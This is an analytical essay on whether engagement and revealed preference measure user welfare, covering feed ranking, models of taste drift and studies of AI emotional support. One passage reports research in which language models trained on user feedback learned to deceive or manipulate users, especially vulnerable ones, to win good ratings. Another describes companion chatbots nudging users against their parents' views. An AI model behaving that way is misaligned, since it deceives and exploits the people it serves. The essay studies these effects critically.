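# Revealed preference as a measure of user welfare for recommender feeds and chat assistants

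## Reading welfare from what people choose

Revealed preference is the method of inferring what people prefer from what they choose among available options. Economists have used it since the late 1930s to explain what people buy. They also use it to judge welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person. If a diner picks the salad when she could have had the sandwich, they conclude that she prefers the salad, and then that she is better off with it. Companies reason in much the same way when they treat heavy use of a product as evidence that it benefits the user. They do this with recommender feeds, which select and order posts or videos for each user, and with chat assistants such as ChatGPT. An old objection in economics is that the inference from choice to welfare fails when tastes adapt to what people consume. Someone who comes to like whatever she gets will keep choosing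 it, whether or not it does her any good.

### Samuelson's method

Economists in the 1930s explained demand by utility, a number that ranks options by how much a person wants them. Nobody could observe utility, and most economists thought it couldn't be measured. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) recounts how the American economist Paul Samuelson set out in 1938 to do without utility and work from observable choices alone.

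Suppose a shopper buys basket a at prices p. If basket b would have cost no more at those prices (p·b ≤ p·a), she could have bought b instead, so a is "revealed preferred" to b. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference requires that she never reverse this preference, so if she buys b on another occasion, at prices q, a must cost more than b at those prices (q·a > q·b).

Suppose a student has $10 a week for coffee and pastries. In the first week each costs $1, and she buys six coffees and four pastries. She could have bought two coffees and six pastries for $8. In the second week coffee rises to $2, and she buys that second basket, which now costs $10. Her choices are consistent because the first basket would now cost $16, more than she has. If coffee had instead fallen to 50 cents and pastries had risen to $1.50, the second basket would still have cost $10, but the first would have cost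 only $9. Buying the second basket at those prices would have reversed her earlier choice, and no fixed ranking of the two baskets would fit both weeks.

In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker strengthened the axiom to rule out longer loops (a over b, b over c, c over a). He showed that, with this change, Samuelson's approach has the same implications for demand as utility theory. In 1967, Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices. Beck notes that the programme began as an attempt to get rid of utility but ended with tools for deriving it. Economists now fit such functions to observed choices and use them to predict unobserved ones.

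The student may have reversed her choice by mistake, because she grew fonder of pastries during the week, or for some other reason. Her purchases alone do not show which. The axiom tests whether choices fit one fixed set of tastes, so taste adaptation, a change in what a person wants caused by what they have consumed or seen, can look like inconsistency. If the change ended before the record began, the record does not show it.

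### Two steps, and what each assumes

The salad example combines two inferences, one from choice to preference and one from preference to welfare. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), the economist Douglas Bernheim sets out three premises that standard welfare economics uses to link choice to welfare. They are that each of us is the best judge of our own well-being, that coherent and stable preferences govern our judgements, and that those preferences guide our choices, so that when we choose we seek to benefit ourselves.

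A choice reveals a preference only if the chooser has correct beliefs. Beck repeats the case of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because he takes it for avocado. Anyone who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would be likely to mispredict what he eats next. Bernheim makes a similar point with two closed boxes. Norma likes bananas better than apples, and apples better than pears. She picks the yellow box because she misremembers it as holding bananas, when in fact it holds pears and the red one holds apples. Bernheim calls her judgement about the fruit direct, since it concerns what she cares about for its own sake, and her judgement about the boxes indirect. Only the indirect judgement is mistaken. Much of what people do on a feed resembles choosing between closed boxes, because they pick an item by its headline or thumbnail before they have seen it.

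Inferring welfare from a choice also requires knowing what the person turned down. A shopper's alternatives follow from prices and income, but someone who watches one more clip at midnight may have passed up the next clip, a different app or an hour of sleep, and the viewing log doesn't show which. Tastes must also stay stable for Monday's choice to be a guide to Friday's. Bernheim considers the assumption of stable tastes untenable. In his view, people often have no existing overall ranking of their options and instead weigh the different aspects of an experience when they have to choose, with weights that can change with the context.

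Some economists define a preference as a pattern in choices, which leaves nothing to infer. Beck argues against this definition, partly on the ground that a preference identical with a choice could never explain that choice. The definition also does little to help with questions of welfare. If "she prefers it" only means "she picks it", any conclusion about her welfare depends entirely on the second inference, from preference to welfare.

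Whether people's choices reveal their welfare depends on what welfare is, and philosophers have long disagreed about this. On preference-satisfaction theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants, though many versions count only the wants she would have if well informed. Hedonists hold that a life goes well or badly according to the pleasure and suffering in it. On objective-list theories, some things, such as friendship, health and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. Only preference-satisfaction theories make satisfied preferences part of welfare itself. On the other two views, a preference is at best evidence of welfare, and the quality of that evidence can vary between products.

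All three camps must account for people who choose for reasons other than their own good. Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, gives the example of a man who must divide a sum of money with a partner. He splits it equally because taking everything would make him feel guilty. He might be happiest if somebody else imposed a split that gave him everything, since he would then have the money without the guilt. But none of his choices can show this. If he could hand the decision to someone who would give him everything, he would still be responsible for the outcome, so he would again pick the equal split. A user who answers every notification because silence would seem rude could be in the same position, choosing to answer each message when she might be better off if none had arrived.

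### The case for deferring to choice

In the 2016 paper, Bernheim explains why economists still rely on choice despite these problems. He starts from the liberal idea that a person's views about her own life carry special authority because the life is hers. He adds that people have access to how they feel, while everyone else has to guess. Finding that Norma has misread a label gives an analyst a reason to set her choice aside, but thinking that she enjoys the wrong things is only a difference of opinion. Bernheim also observes that behavioural economists mostly find mistakes in limited domains, which does not show that people choose badly in general.

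Bernheim also explains why choice should come before what people report about their happiness. A policy adviser wants to select the option that will do a person the most good overall. A person choosing for herself has the same aim, but a person answering a survey has a different one. For example, Norma says at a party that she would be happier with wine, then takes a soda because she has to drive home. She reads "happier" narrowly when she answers, but considers everything she cares about when she chooses. He still treats such reports as useful evidence about what people would choose if they were well informed.

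Other defences do not assume that people know what is best for them. Thoma (2021) points out in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* that one can defer to people's own views out of respect for their autonomy, or because the state should stay neutral between conceptions of the good life, even if those people may be wrong about what is good for them. This reasoning is also appealing for feeds. If a company overrode its users' choices, some employee would have to decide that a man's two hours of football clips were worth less than two hours of Italian lessons, and it is hard to see what would entitle the employee to do so.

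Respect for autonomy is a reason to let people have what they choose, but it is not evidence that what they choose is good for them. A company can cite autonomy to explain why it does not ration football clips. To cite hours watched as a benefit, it needs the stronger claim that its users choose knowledgeably and for their own good.

Kolmar (2026), in *The Hidden Objectivism of Revealed-Preference Welfare Economics*, also challenges the hope of sparing outsiders any judgement about value. He argues that nobody can infer welfare from behaviour without taking a stand on what people ought to care about. He lists several questions that behaviour alone leaves open, including how the analyst should divide up the alternatives, what the preferences range over and how preferences map onto experience. He adds that people lack acquaintance with options they have never tried. On a feed, the answer can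 depend on whether the analyst treats the clip or the evening as the unit of choice, because a user who chose forty times in a row to continue may never have chosen to spend her evening that way. Kolmar's argument casts doubt on the claim that deferring to people's choices imposes nothing, but even if he is right, deferring to an informed choice can still impose far less than ignoring it.

### How feeds and assistants use choices

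A shop that records what its customers buy is, roughly, an observer. A feed also decides what to put in front of them. X (2026), the social network, describes in the documentation for its "For You" feed how this works. The system gathers recent posts from accounts that the user follows, along with others from the wider network, and filters out duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. A model then takes the user's engagement history (what she liked, replied to, shared and so on) and predicts, for each remaining post, the probability of fifteen different actions. These include liking, replying, clicking and lingering on the post, as well as muting or blocking its author and reporting it. The score of a post is a weighted sum:

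score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Actions such as likes and shares have positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. After some adjustments, for instance to avoid a run of posts by one author, the posts with the highest scores go to the top.

The ranking depends heavily on the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −50. A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.1% chance of a report scores 0.15. Another, with chances of 5%, 3% and 0.2%, scores 0.25 and ranks higher, although the user is half as likely to like it and twice as likely to report it. Whoever sets the weights decides how much a reply is worth relative to a like, rather than learning it from the user's behaviour.

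Developers of chat assistants use feedback at a different stage, when they tune the underlying language model by scoring its replies and making high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI reports that an April 2025 ChatGPT update, which turned out too eager to please, added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company also tests promising models on a small share of users and compares ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some developers aim at engagement more directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving chat models in a live product, describes stand-in models that score each reply, which were needed because a training algorithm cannot optimise an engagement count directly. The main one predicts which reply people would prefer, and auxiliary ones, trained on real user interactions, predict how users will behave. The behavioural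 signals stay in a supporting role because they remain noisy even after heavy filtering.

In both feeds and chat assistants, users' past choices affect the options they get next, and their choices among those options become new data. A user can click only on what the feed shows her, so her click history partly reflects how the feed ranked items. If exposure also changes what she wants, for example through habit or learning, the system is fitting itself to tastes it helped produce.

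Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that research on recommender systems has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate, and so no explicit theory of which preferences matter for welfare. That literature, they write, usually describes a recommender as estimating users' preferences and then finding good items for them. This description amounts to a moral justification, since it assumes that satisfying preferences makes users better off. Khosrowi and Beck find that, instead of defending this assumption with a theory of its own, the field alludes to older economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have since contradicted. They doubt that recommenders use genuine information about welfare-relevant preferences at all, and they sketch a research programme to supply the missing foundations.

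X's documentation contains a small example of the habit. It uses a user's engagement history as the basis for what is "relevant" to her, and a predicted block or report as the basis for what she would "likely dislike", with no mention that either is an inference. None of this establishes that feeds leave people worse off. Khosrowi and Beck's complaint is about justification, and a recommender with no theory behind it might still do its users a lot of good. Finding out whether it does requires some measure of how they fare.

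### Four measures

Companies and researchers have four main candidate measures of user welfare. One is the engagement metric, a count of use such as clicks, watch time, messages sent or return visits. Engagement data are easy to collect in large amounts. Of the four measures, engagement is the closest to revealed preference, so it tracks welfare only if use reflects what people want and what they want is good for them.

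A satisfaction rating is a user's own judgement of an item, a session or a product, given when the company asks for it. It can be anything from a thumbs-up to a long survey. Ratings can pick up regret that clicks don't show, but they depend heavily on how users interpret the question.

Willingness to accept is the smallest payment for which a person would give up access for a stated period. Someone who would quit a feed for a month for $40, but not for $30, has a willingness to accept between $30 and $40. This measure relies on a choice about the whole product, with money at stake, instead of a choice about the next clip. Because it still relies on choice, it requires the same assumptions about beliefs, tastes and motives.

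The last approach, a counterfactual welfare test, compares how users fare with a product to how they would have fared without it or with another version. In a deactivation experiment, researchers pay a randomly selected group of existing users to stop using the product for a time, and compare them with users who keep using it. This method does not assume that users choose what is good for them. But researchers must still decide which outcomes count as faring well, and past use may have already shaped the participants' tastes.

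## How tastes adapt to feeds and assistants

Suppose a woman watches ten minutes of cooking videos a day in January and an hour a day in June. She may have found that the videos are better than she expected, come to care about cooking, started opening the app out of habit, or given up on the travel films that her feed stopped showing her. Only some of these explanations involve taste adaptation, and they have different implications for whether the extra fifty minutes do her any good.

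### Learning what an option is like

Some of the clearest evidence that people learn from recommendations comes from MovieLens, a non-commercial site that recommends films without hosting them. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) took the 750 films that the site ranked highest for each of more than 1,000 users and randomly divided each user's films into three groups. For six months, the site recommended films only from the first group. The researchers asked users what they expected of films in the second, which drew attention to those films without recommending them, and left the third alone. Users watched 1.2% of the films in the third group. Asking about a film raised that figure by 0.2 percentage points, and recommending it raised the figure by 1.8. Where users had been unsure about a film, a recommendation also brought their expectations closer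 to the site's prediction, and users were more likely to watch films they expected to like. Recommendations could have these effects without changing users' taste in films.

Users of chat assistants can make similar discoveries. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) finds that people underestimate how much companion chatbots, which companies sell for friendship or romance, relieve their loneliness. Someone who tries one and finds that it helps more than she expected has a reason to come back, even though her desire for relief hasn't changed.

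### Changes in what people want

People can also acquire a taste. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In one experiment it describes, people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products with different proportions, and each extra viewing raised their ratings of those proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. Similarly, a user who dislikes sport could warm to it after seeing enough clips in a feed.

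People who use chat assistants may come to prefer a partner who demands little. Some participants in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) described relationships with AI companions in which they could focus almost entirely on their own needs. The paper suggests that this may make the compromise and mutual care in human relationships feel less worthwhile. Participants' accounts can't establish this, because people who already have little patience for compromise may be more likely to take up AI companions.

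A habit can increase use without increasing enjoyment, because people can come to want something more without liking it more. A commuter who has opened the same feed at the same bus stop for a year may open it before thinking about what he wants to watch. An office worker who runs every email past a chat assistant may keep doing so even for two-line replies that need no help.

Boredom has the opposite effect. In a study that Curmei and colleagues cite, listeners' happiness with a song fell by 15 points on a 100-point scale between ten seconds and one minute of listening. A feed user may tire of similar clips, and an assistant's compliments may please her for a week but irritate her after a month. The experiments lasted seconds or days, so they are only a rough guide to how tastes change over months of use.

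People may also resign themselves to poor options. The standard example is the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster (2016), in *Sour grapes*, a chapter of a 1983 book, calls such preferences adaptive preferences. (The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker uses the same term for preferences that shift towards whatever a person currently has.) Elster asks why satisfying people's wants should be the standard for social choice if people fit their wants to what they can get. By that standard, the fox loses nothing when somebody keeps him from the grapes, because he thinks they are sour, but he thinks so only because he cannot have them. On Elster's account, people change their preferences unconsciously, in response to the discomfort of a desire they cannot fulfil (LibreTexts, *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*). A user whose feed has stopped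 showing her friends' posts might decide that she never cared for them. A man who cannot afford a therapist and talks to a chatbot instead might decide that therapists are overrated.

Finally, a system can steer a person's tastes in a direction that benefits the system's owner. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, for instance because more content exists for them. A feed that maximises long-run engagement therefore does better if its users develop those tastes. The AI companions in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) often expressed needs of their own, and users felt responsible for meeting them. When one participant's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion said they might not understand how precious such fulfilment was to her. Another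 participant suspected that the platform was partly trying to nudge users into chatting. We cannot tell from users' accounts whether a company intended this, but a company that earns more from longer conversations would benefit either way.

### Why it matters whether beliefs or tastes have changed

Learning changes beliefs, while acquired tastes, habits and boredom change what a person wants. Resignation and steering can change beliefs or wants. Aesop's fox, resigned to not reaching the grapes, wrongly decides they are sour, but he could have judged them correctly and lost his appetite for them. A companion chatbot can steer a user by misleading her about her parents, which changes her beliefs, or by accustoming her to constant attention, which changes her tastes.

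When people's beliefs change but their tastes don't, their tastes remain a fixed standard for judging the result. In Bernheim's example of the closed boxes, telling Norma which box holds the bananas changes her choice of box but not her ranking of fruit, and she is now better off by that ranking. So if people use a product more because they have learned something true about it, their later choices are better evidence of their welfare than their earlier ones. If they have come to believe something false, the earlier choices are better evidence. But if Norma comes to prefer pears, a box of pears is an improvement over a box of bananas by her new ranking and not by her old one. Her choices don't show which ranking to use, because each ranking fits the choices she made while she held it.

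### A model of preference amplification

A recommender's predictions may improve because it is learning a user's fixed taste, or because her taste is drifting towards what it shows her. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) formally models this feedback loop for matrix factorisation, a standard method that describes each user and item by a short list of numbers.

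For a film, the numbers in the list x might stand for genre, length and language. The user's list u holds the system's estimate of how much she values each of them. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up gives the item's score, s = u·x. The system turns this score into a predicted probability that she will like the item:

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 means a 50% chance. The system then picks an item at random, with probability proportional to e^(βs), where s is the item's score. It nearly always shows the highest-scoring items when β is large, and tries lower-scoring ones more often as β gets smaller.

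Kalimeris and colleagues build drift into the user's reaction. Her true probability of liking the item is

π(x) = σ(s) + γ · α · r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 · s · e^(−s²)

The drift function r has the same sign as the item's score. It is strongest at scores of about ±0.7 and fades for items on which the user already has a firm opinion. The user's sensitivity γ lies between 0 and 1, and the scaling factor α keeps the result a valid probability (it equals 1 − σ(s) for positive scores and σ(s) for negative ones).

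After each reaction the system corrects its estimate. On average, the correction is

new u = u + η · Σ f(x) · (π(x) − σ(s)) · x

where f(x) is the probability of showing item x and η is the learning rate. If the user behaved exactly as predicted, the bracket would be zero and u would stay where it was.

For a user with γ = 0.5 and an item with a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance that she will like the item, but with drift the true chance is 79%. If the system shows only this item, with η = 1 and a list x of length 1, the score rises to 0.67, the prediction to 66% and the true chance to 83%. If the item's score starts at −0.5 instead, the system predicts 38%, the true chance is 21%, and the score falls to −0.67.

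Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, as long as the items vary along every feature, this process has a single resting point, at u = 0, where the user is as likely to like any item as not. From any other starting point, each correction makes u longer, because the correction for every item has the same sign as its score. They also state that if the features are uncorrelated, every nonzero score keeps its sign and moves further from zero. This is easiest to see when no two items share a feature, since each score then changes only through its own correction.

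They then ran simulations, some with 100,000 invented items and others that started from real film and song ratings but simulated the users' reactions. The predicted chance that a user would like an item moved towards 0 or 1, and recommendations concentrated on items that resembled the user's starting profile. More sensitive users drifted faster. In a further simulation, "problematic" items made up between 0.1% and 1% of all items, and users who leaned towards them still received more and more of them.

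The team also ran a three-week field test on Facebook's video recommender, with 37,000 users in each of two groups. All of them had been seeing borderline nudity in more than 25% of their videos, on average over a week. For one group, the researchers multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. That group saw progressively less of this content, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The feed could therefore reduce exposure without losing engagement, but the test did not measure drift. The same result could occur if the users' tastes had been constant and the recommender had estimated them wrongly.

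### Psychologically grounded models

The theorems assume that users drift in this way. Curmei and colleagues object that in this model the system's estimate acts directly on the user's true preferences. A user's chance of liking an item depends on the score the system has given it, even if she has never seen it, so a wrong estimate would change her tastes by itself. They also doubt that real people end up consuming one type of content with near certainty, and cite audits of real platforms that did not find the strong extremism theoretical models imply.

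Curmei and colleagues base their models on effects that psychologists have documented. Under mere exposure, a user's taste moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each item she sees. For example, if her taste starts at 0, the item is at 1 and the fraction is 0.1, three viewings move her taste to 0.1, then 0.19, then 0.271. Her taste gets closer to the item but never goes past it. Under operant conditioning, in which rewards strengthen behaviour, her taste moves towards items that beat her recent average and away from items that fall short of it. Under hedonic adaptation, her taste returns to a personal baseline whatever the feed shows. Curmei and colleagues prove that tastes stay bounded under any mixture of the three effects.

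In simulations, these users behave quite differently from one another. With mere exposure, a recommender that always shows the top-scoring item pulls the user's taste to that item and holds it there. With conditioning, the same recommender produces cycles in taste. The user likes an item more each time it beats her expectations, until her expectations catch up. A slight disappointment then starts a decline that ends in complete boredom, and eventually another item surprises her. The researchers found no evidence of such cycles in the psychological literature and recommend testing for them on a real platform.

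They also simulated a recommender that shows only items in the direction the user's tastes last moved. When users came to like what they were shown (mere exposure), it moved them through the range of content faster than the standard method did, with higher engagement and more varied consumption. It did worse when tastes were fixed. A company that tracked only engagement and variety would have preferred the recommender designed to move its users' tastes.

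### Judging a feed by more than one set of tastes

Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose a way to measure such influence by comparing the engagement a recommender achieves with how users would have valued the same items under other tastes. One comparison uses the tastes users started with, and another uses the tastes they would have developed if a recommender had shown them items at random, a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

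They tested the idea on simulated users, whose tastes shift towards those they expect the feed to satisfy. A short-sighted recommender maximised engagement at each step, and a long-horizon one maximised total engagement. A third also optimised for the long run, but gave equal weight to engagement and to the two other measures.

| Recommender (simulated users) | Value by current tastes | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under random recommendations |
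|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, balanced objective | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by shifting users toward tastes that made their choices easier to predict. The items users ended up choosing were worth roughly nothing when judged by their initial tastes. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that this strategy would increase engagement, and they caution that real settings may not reward it. They also do not treat every change from initial tastes as harmful, since people's tastes change even without a feed.

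A system can have an incentive to change users' tastes even if nobody intends to manipulate them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. He values the first one the system shows him at −100 and each one after that at +100. Over more than two rounds, a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur does best by converting him.

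Agarwal and Brown (2024), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, study a recommender that can only offer a menu from which the user picks. They prove that, if a user's preferences depend most on her recent choices and she likes things more as they become familiar, the recommender can do about as well in the long run as it would with nearly any mix of consumption it might aim for. The theorem is about idealised users, but it shows that choosing freely at every step doesn't necessarily protect someone from being led.

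There is less work of this kind on assistants. Most metrics and modelling techniques for language models do not account for changing preferences, according to *Long-term Measurements* (2026). In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users into giving good ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to target them and behaved properly with everyone else. However, a model can get a good rating without changing a user's tastes, so this experiment is better evidence about user feedback than about users' lasting preferences.

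### Experiments on choosing a listener

The best evidence from real people concerns emotional support. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 1,951 participants. The first was a survey. In the other two, participants recalled a recent emotional experience, rated what they expected from telling a human or an AI about it, and then said which they would prefer. Regardless of preference, the researchers randomly assigned each person to a five-minute text chat with an AI or another participant. They told people which partner they had, and gave the human and AI listeners the same instruction to be supportive. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other.

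Afterwards, participants chose between an AI and a human stranger for their next significant emotional experience. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The effect appeared whether people had initially wanted an AI or a human.

Shi and colleagues report group sizes, so these figures can be compared with the participants' first choices. In the AI group, 67.7% had already preferred an AI, so the share rose by only about two points. In the human group, 62.2% had preferred an AI, so the share fell by about 17 points. The human listeners seem to have changed more minds than the AI did. This comparison is rough because the human option was "another participant" in the first question and "a human stranger" in the second, which might have put some people in both groups off choosing a human.

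Participants' ratings of their partners changed too. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the AI found it 1.07 points more emotionally supportive and 0.52 points less judgmental than they had expected. Those of them who had wanted a human rated the AI's support as highly as people who had wanted an AI had expected to rate it. People who talked to a human found their partner 1.23 points less judgmental than expected, but no more supportive overall. Those of them who had wanted a human rated their partner's support 0.69 points lower than they had expected.

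The AI did better than the human listeners on empathy, enjoyment and the desire to continue only among people who had chosen it. People who had wanted a human but talked to the AI were also more satisfied than those who talked to a human, though by a smaller margin. Yet when a language model scored the AI's replies for empathy, the scores did not differ between people who had chosen the AI and those who had not, so the same quality of reply felt better to people who had wanted it.

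A choice made right after a chat may not last, so the team also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI. The 981 participants in the final sample used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choosing. At the start and end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could name both an AI and a human. Overall, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%.

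| Conversation topics | Chose AI, day 1 → day 28 | Chose a human, day 1 → day 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

The groups differed somewhat at the start, but after the researchers controlled for this, the shift towards AI was still significantly larger in the personal and open-ended groups than in the non-personal group. Only the personal group showed a clearly larger fall in choosing a human. The open-ended group shifted towards AI even though fewer than a tenth of its conversations were mainly about emotional support. This fits the argument of *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), by four of the same authors, that people often come across such support during routine use and then choose it more often.

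### Changed taste or corrected belief?

Shi and colleagues call the result path dependence, meaning that earlier experiences influence later choices. Either learning or taste change would produce it. Learning seems the better explanation for the five-minute chats, because participants had underestimated how supported they would feel, and five minutes is very little time to acquire a taste. The people who talked to a human similarly learned that strangers are less judgmental than they had feared.

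The ratings do not prove that missing information explains the shift, however. Items such as feeling heard or feeling close to the partner measure how much someone enjoyed the conversation as well as what she believes about it. A person who was starting to like confiding in a machine would also give higher ratings. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell another group, before they choose, how supported earlier participants had felt. If this group chose the AI as often as people who had tried it, missing information would explain the shift. Otherwise, something about the experience itself would have to explain it.

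The month-long study is harder to interpret. The non-personal group used ChatGPT every day and its preferences did not shift, so familiarity with the product is not enough to change them. People may need personal conversations with the assistant to learn that it is good at them, or they may equally need them to acquire the taste. Twelve of the thirteen conversational behaviours that the researchers measured, including the AI's validation of users' feelings, predicted a later preference for AI, but these correlations fit both explanations.

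Even if all the participants had simply learned how supportive the AI is, they would have learned only part of what matters to them. A chat can correct their forecasts of how the next one will feel, but it can't show them how a year of such chats would affect their friendships. Shi and colleagues did not track whom participants turned to for support or how their well-being changed over time.

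## Why adaptation can make engagement uninformative

When the woman who watches cooking videos goes up to an hour a day, the company that runs the feed sees only the rise. The argument that the rise may tell the company nothing about her welfare has three premises and a conclusion:

1. How much she uses the feed reflects what she wants at the time.
2. Using the feed changes what she wants later, and this change can do her good or harm.
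3. She does not foresee the change, or she foresees it but gives it no weight when she decides how much to watch.
4. So the same amount of use is compatible with a feed that benefits her and with a feed that harms her.

Suppose two viewers each spend an hour a day on the app, and one has learned to cook from it while the other has lost sleep. If neither thinks about these effects when opening the app, their viewing logs can match to the minute.

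Whether to judge her welfare by her old tastes or her new ones is a separate problem. Mattauch and Hepburn (2016) raise it for public policy in *Climate policy when preferences are endogenous*, where they argue that a policy that shapes preferences also shapes the scale on which we are supposed to judge it. The argument about the feed would hold even if everybody agreed on a fixed scale of welfare, because her use of the feed might still not show where she falls on it.

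### Uninformative, biased and noisy

A measure is uninformative about welfare if it would read the same whether the product helped or harmed the user. This is a more serious fault than bias or noise. A biased bathroom scale that always adds two kilos still shows who is heavier, and its owner can subtract the two kilos. If a scale is noisy, with readings that vary by a kilo either way, its owner can average ten of them. Neither method helps if the scale is stuck at 70. If watch time is uninformative in the same way, a company with a billion users learns no more about their welfare from it than a company with a hundred.

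Watch time could still be useful for other purposes. It tells a company how many adverts it can show, for instance.

### A worked example

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. A user's welfare in a given week is

u = x − x²/2 + 0.5xS + gS

Here x is how much she uses the product that week, and S is the habit she has built up through past use. The first two terms mean that each further bit of use is worth less than the one before. The third means that use is more rewarding to someone with the habit. The last term, gS, is the habit's effect on her life, regardless of how much she uses the product that week. g is positive for the woman who has learned to cook and negative for the man who sleeps badly. Each week, S moves halfway towards that week's use.

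A user who looks only at the current week keeps going until a little more use would add nothing to that week's welfare. The gain from a little more is 1 − x + 0.5S, so she stops at

x = 1 + 0.5S

This rule does not contain g because her past use has already fixed S by the time she chooses, so gS is the same whatever she does this week. The table shows two users who start with no habit, one with g = 0.5 and the other with g = −1.5.

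| Week | Habit (S) | Use (x) | Welfare if g = 0.5 | Welfare if g = −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 1.47 | −0.28 |
| 4 | 1.16 | 1.58 | 1.82 | −0.49 |
| Long run | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

Use settles where x and S are both 2, and welfare settles at 2 + 2g. Someone who never starts has a welfare of 0, so the first user eventually gains 3 a week and the second loses 1, even though their use is identical in every week. Even a free trial would not reveal this difference, because both enjoy the first week equally.

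Once use has settled, x equals S and the squared terms cancel, leaving a welfare of (1 + g)x. The product benefits the user if g is above −1 and harms them if g is below −1. The amount of use affects the size of the benefit or harm, but not which one occurs.

A company that chose between versions of a product by their engagement could therefore pick the worse one. Suppose a new version is slightly more fun, so the first term becomes 1.1x, but it builds a worse habit, so g falls from 0.5 to −0.5. Use settles at 2.2 instead of 2, which is 10% higher, but welfare falls from 3 to 1.32.

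The example doesn't prove that engagement and welfare are unrelated across real products. If the products people enjoy most also tended to build the best habits, heavy use would be a sign of higher welfare even though no user ever thought about g. But usage alone can't show whether this is so, and somebody would have to measure the effects of the habits separately.

In *Digital Addiction*, the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) applied the same formula to real phone use by fitting a model to data from an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. The example is a special case of their model, except that it leaves out temptation. Their φ, the direct effect of the habit on the user, is the example's g. If people consider only the present, φ has no influence on their use, so it cannot be inferred from any record of use. If people give the future some weight, φ does influence their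 use, but Allcott and colleagues could not separate its influence from the product's ordinary appeal. They conclude that they cannot do a full welfare analysis. They write that after a longer period of lower use, people might find more peace of mind, or they might regret losing contact with friends and family online.

### Use as a sign of current wants

The premise that use reflects what people want at the time favors engagement metrics. People open videos because of misleading thumbnails, and temptation can keep them watching for longer than they would have chosen in advance. When this happens, use overstates the value of even the current week's viewing. The case against engagement metrics doesn't depend on this, since the users in the example make no mistakes about the current week.

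### Changed tastes or accumulated skill

There is good evidence that past use of feeds raises later use. Allcott and colleagues randomly selected about a quarter of their participants and offered them $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their smartphone use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers over three weeks. During that time, this group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the control group. After the payments stopped, the difference was 19 minutes a day over the next three weeks and 12 minutes a day over the three weeks after that.

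This persistence does not show that the participants' tastes had changed. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes"), propose that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices or incomes, broadly defined to include the value of a person's time. Their main example is the economist Alfred Marshall's observation that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker argue that his taste stays the same while he gets better at listening, and they call the skill he accumulates "consumption capital". Because he now gets more appreciation from each hour, the same amount of appreciation takes less time, and he consumes more of it.

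They call this a beneficial addiction. In a harmful addiction, consumption reduces the capital. Each use of heroin makes euphoria harder to produce later. The user's taste for euphoria does not change here either, but he needs more and more heroin if he insists on roughly the same euphoria.

If Stigler and Becker are right, the premise that products change tastes is false as worded, but the argument still holds because the example needs only a link between past use and present behaviour. The formula for u stays the same throughout the example, so we could call S a skill instead of a habit and say that the user's tastes never changed. She would still choose x = 1 + 0.5S, which doesn't depend on g. The fixed formula also lets us say that one user gains 3 and the other loses 1. If their tastes had changed, we would first have to decide which tastes to judge by.

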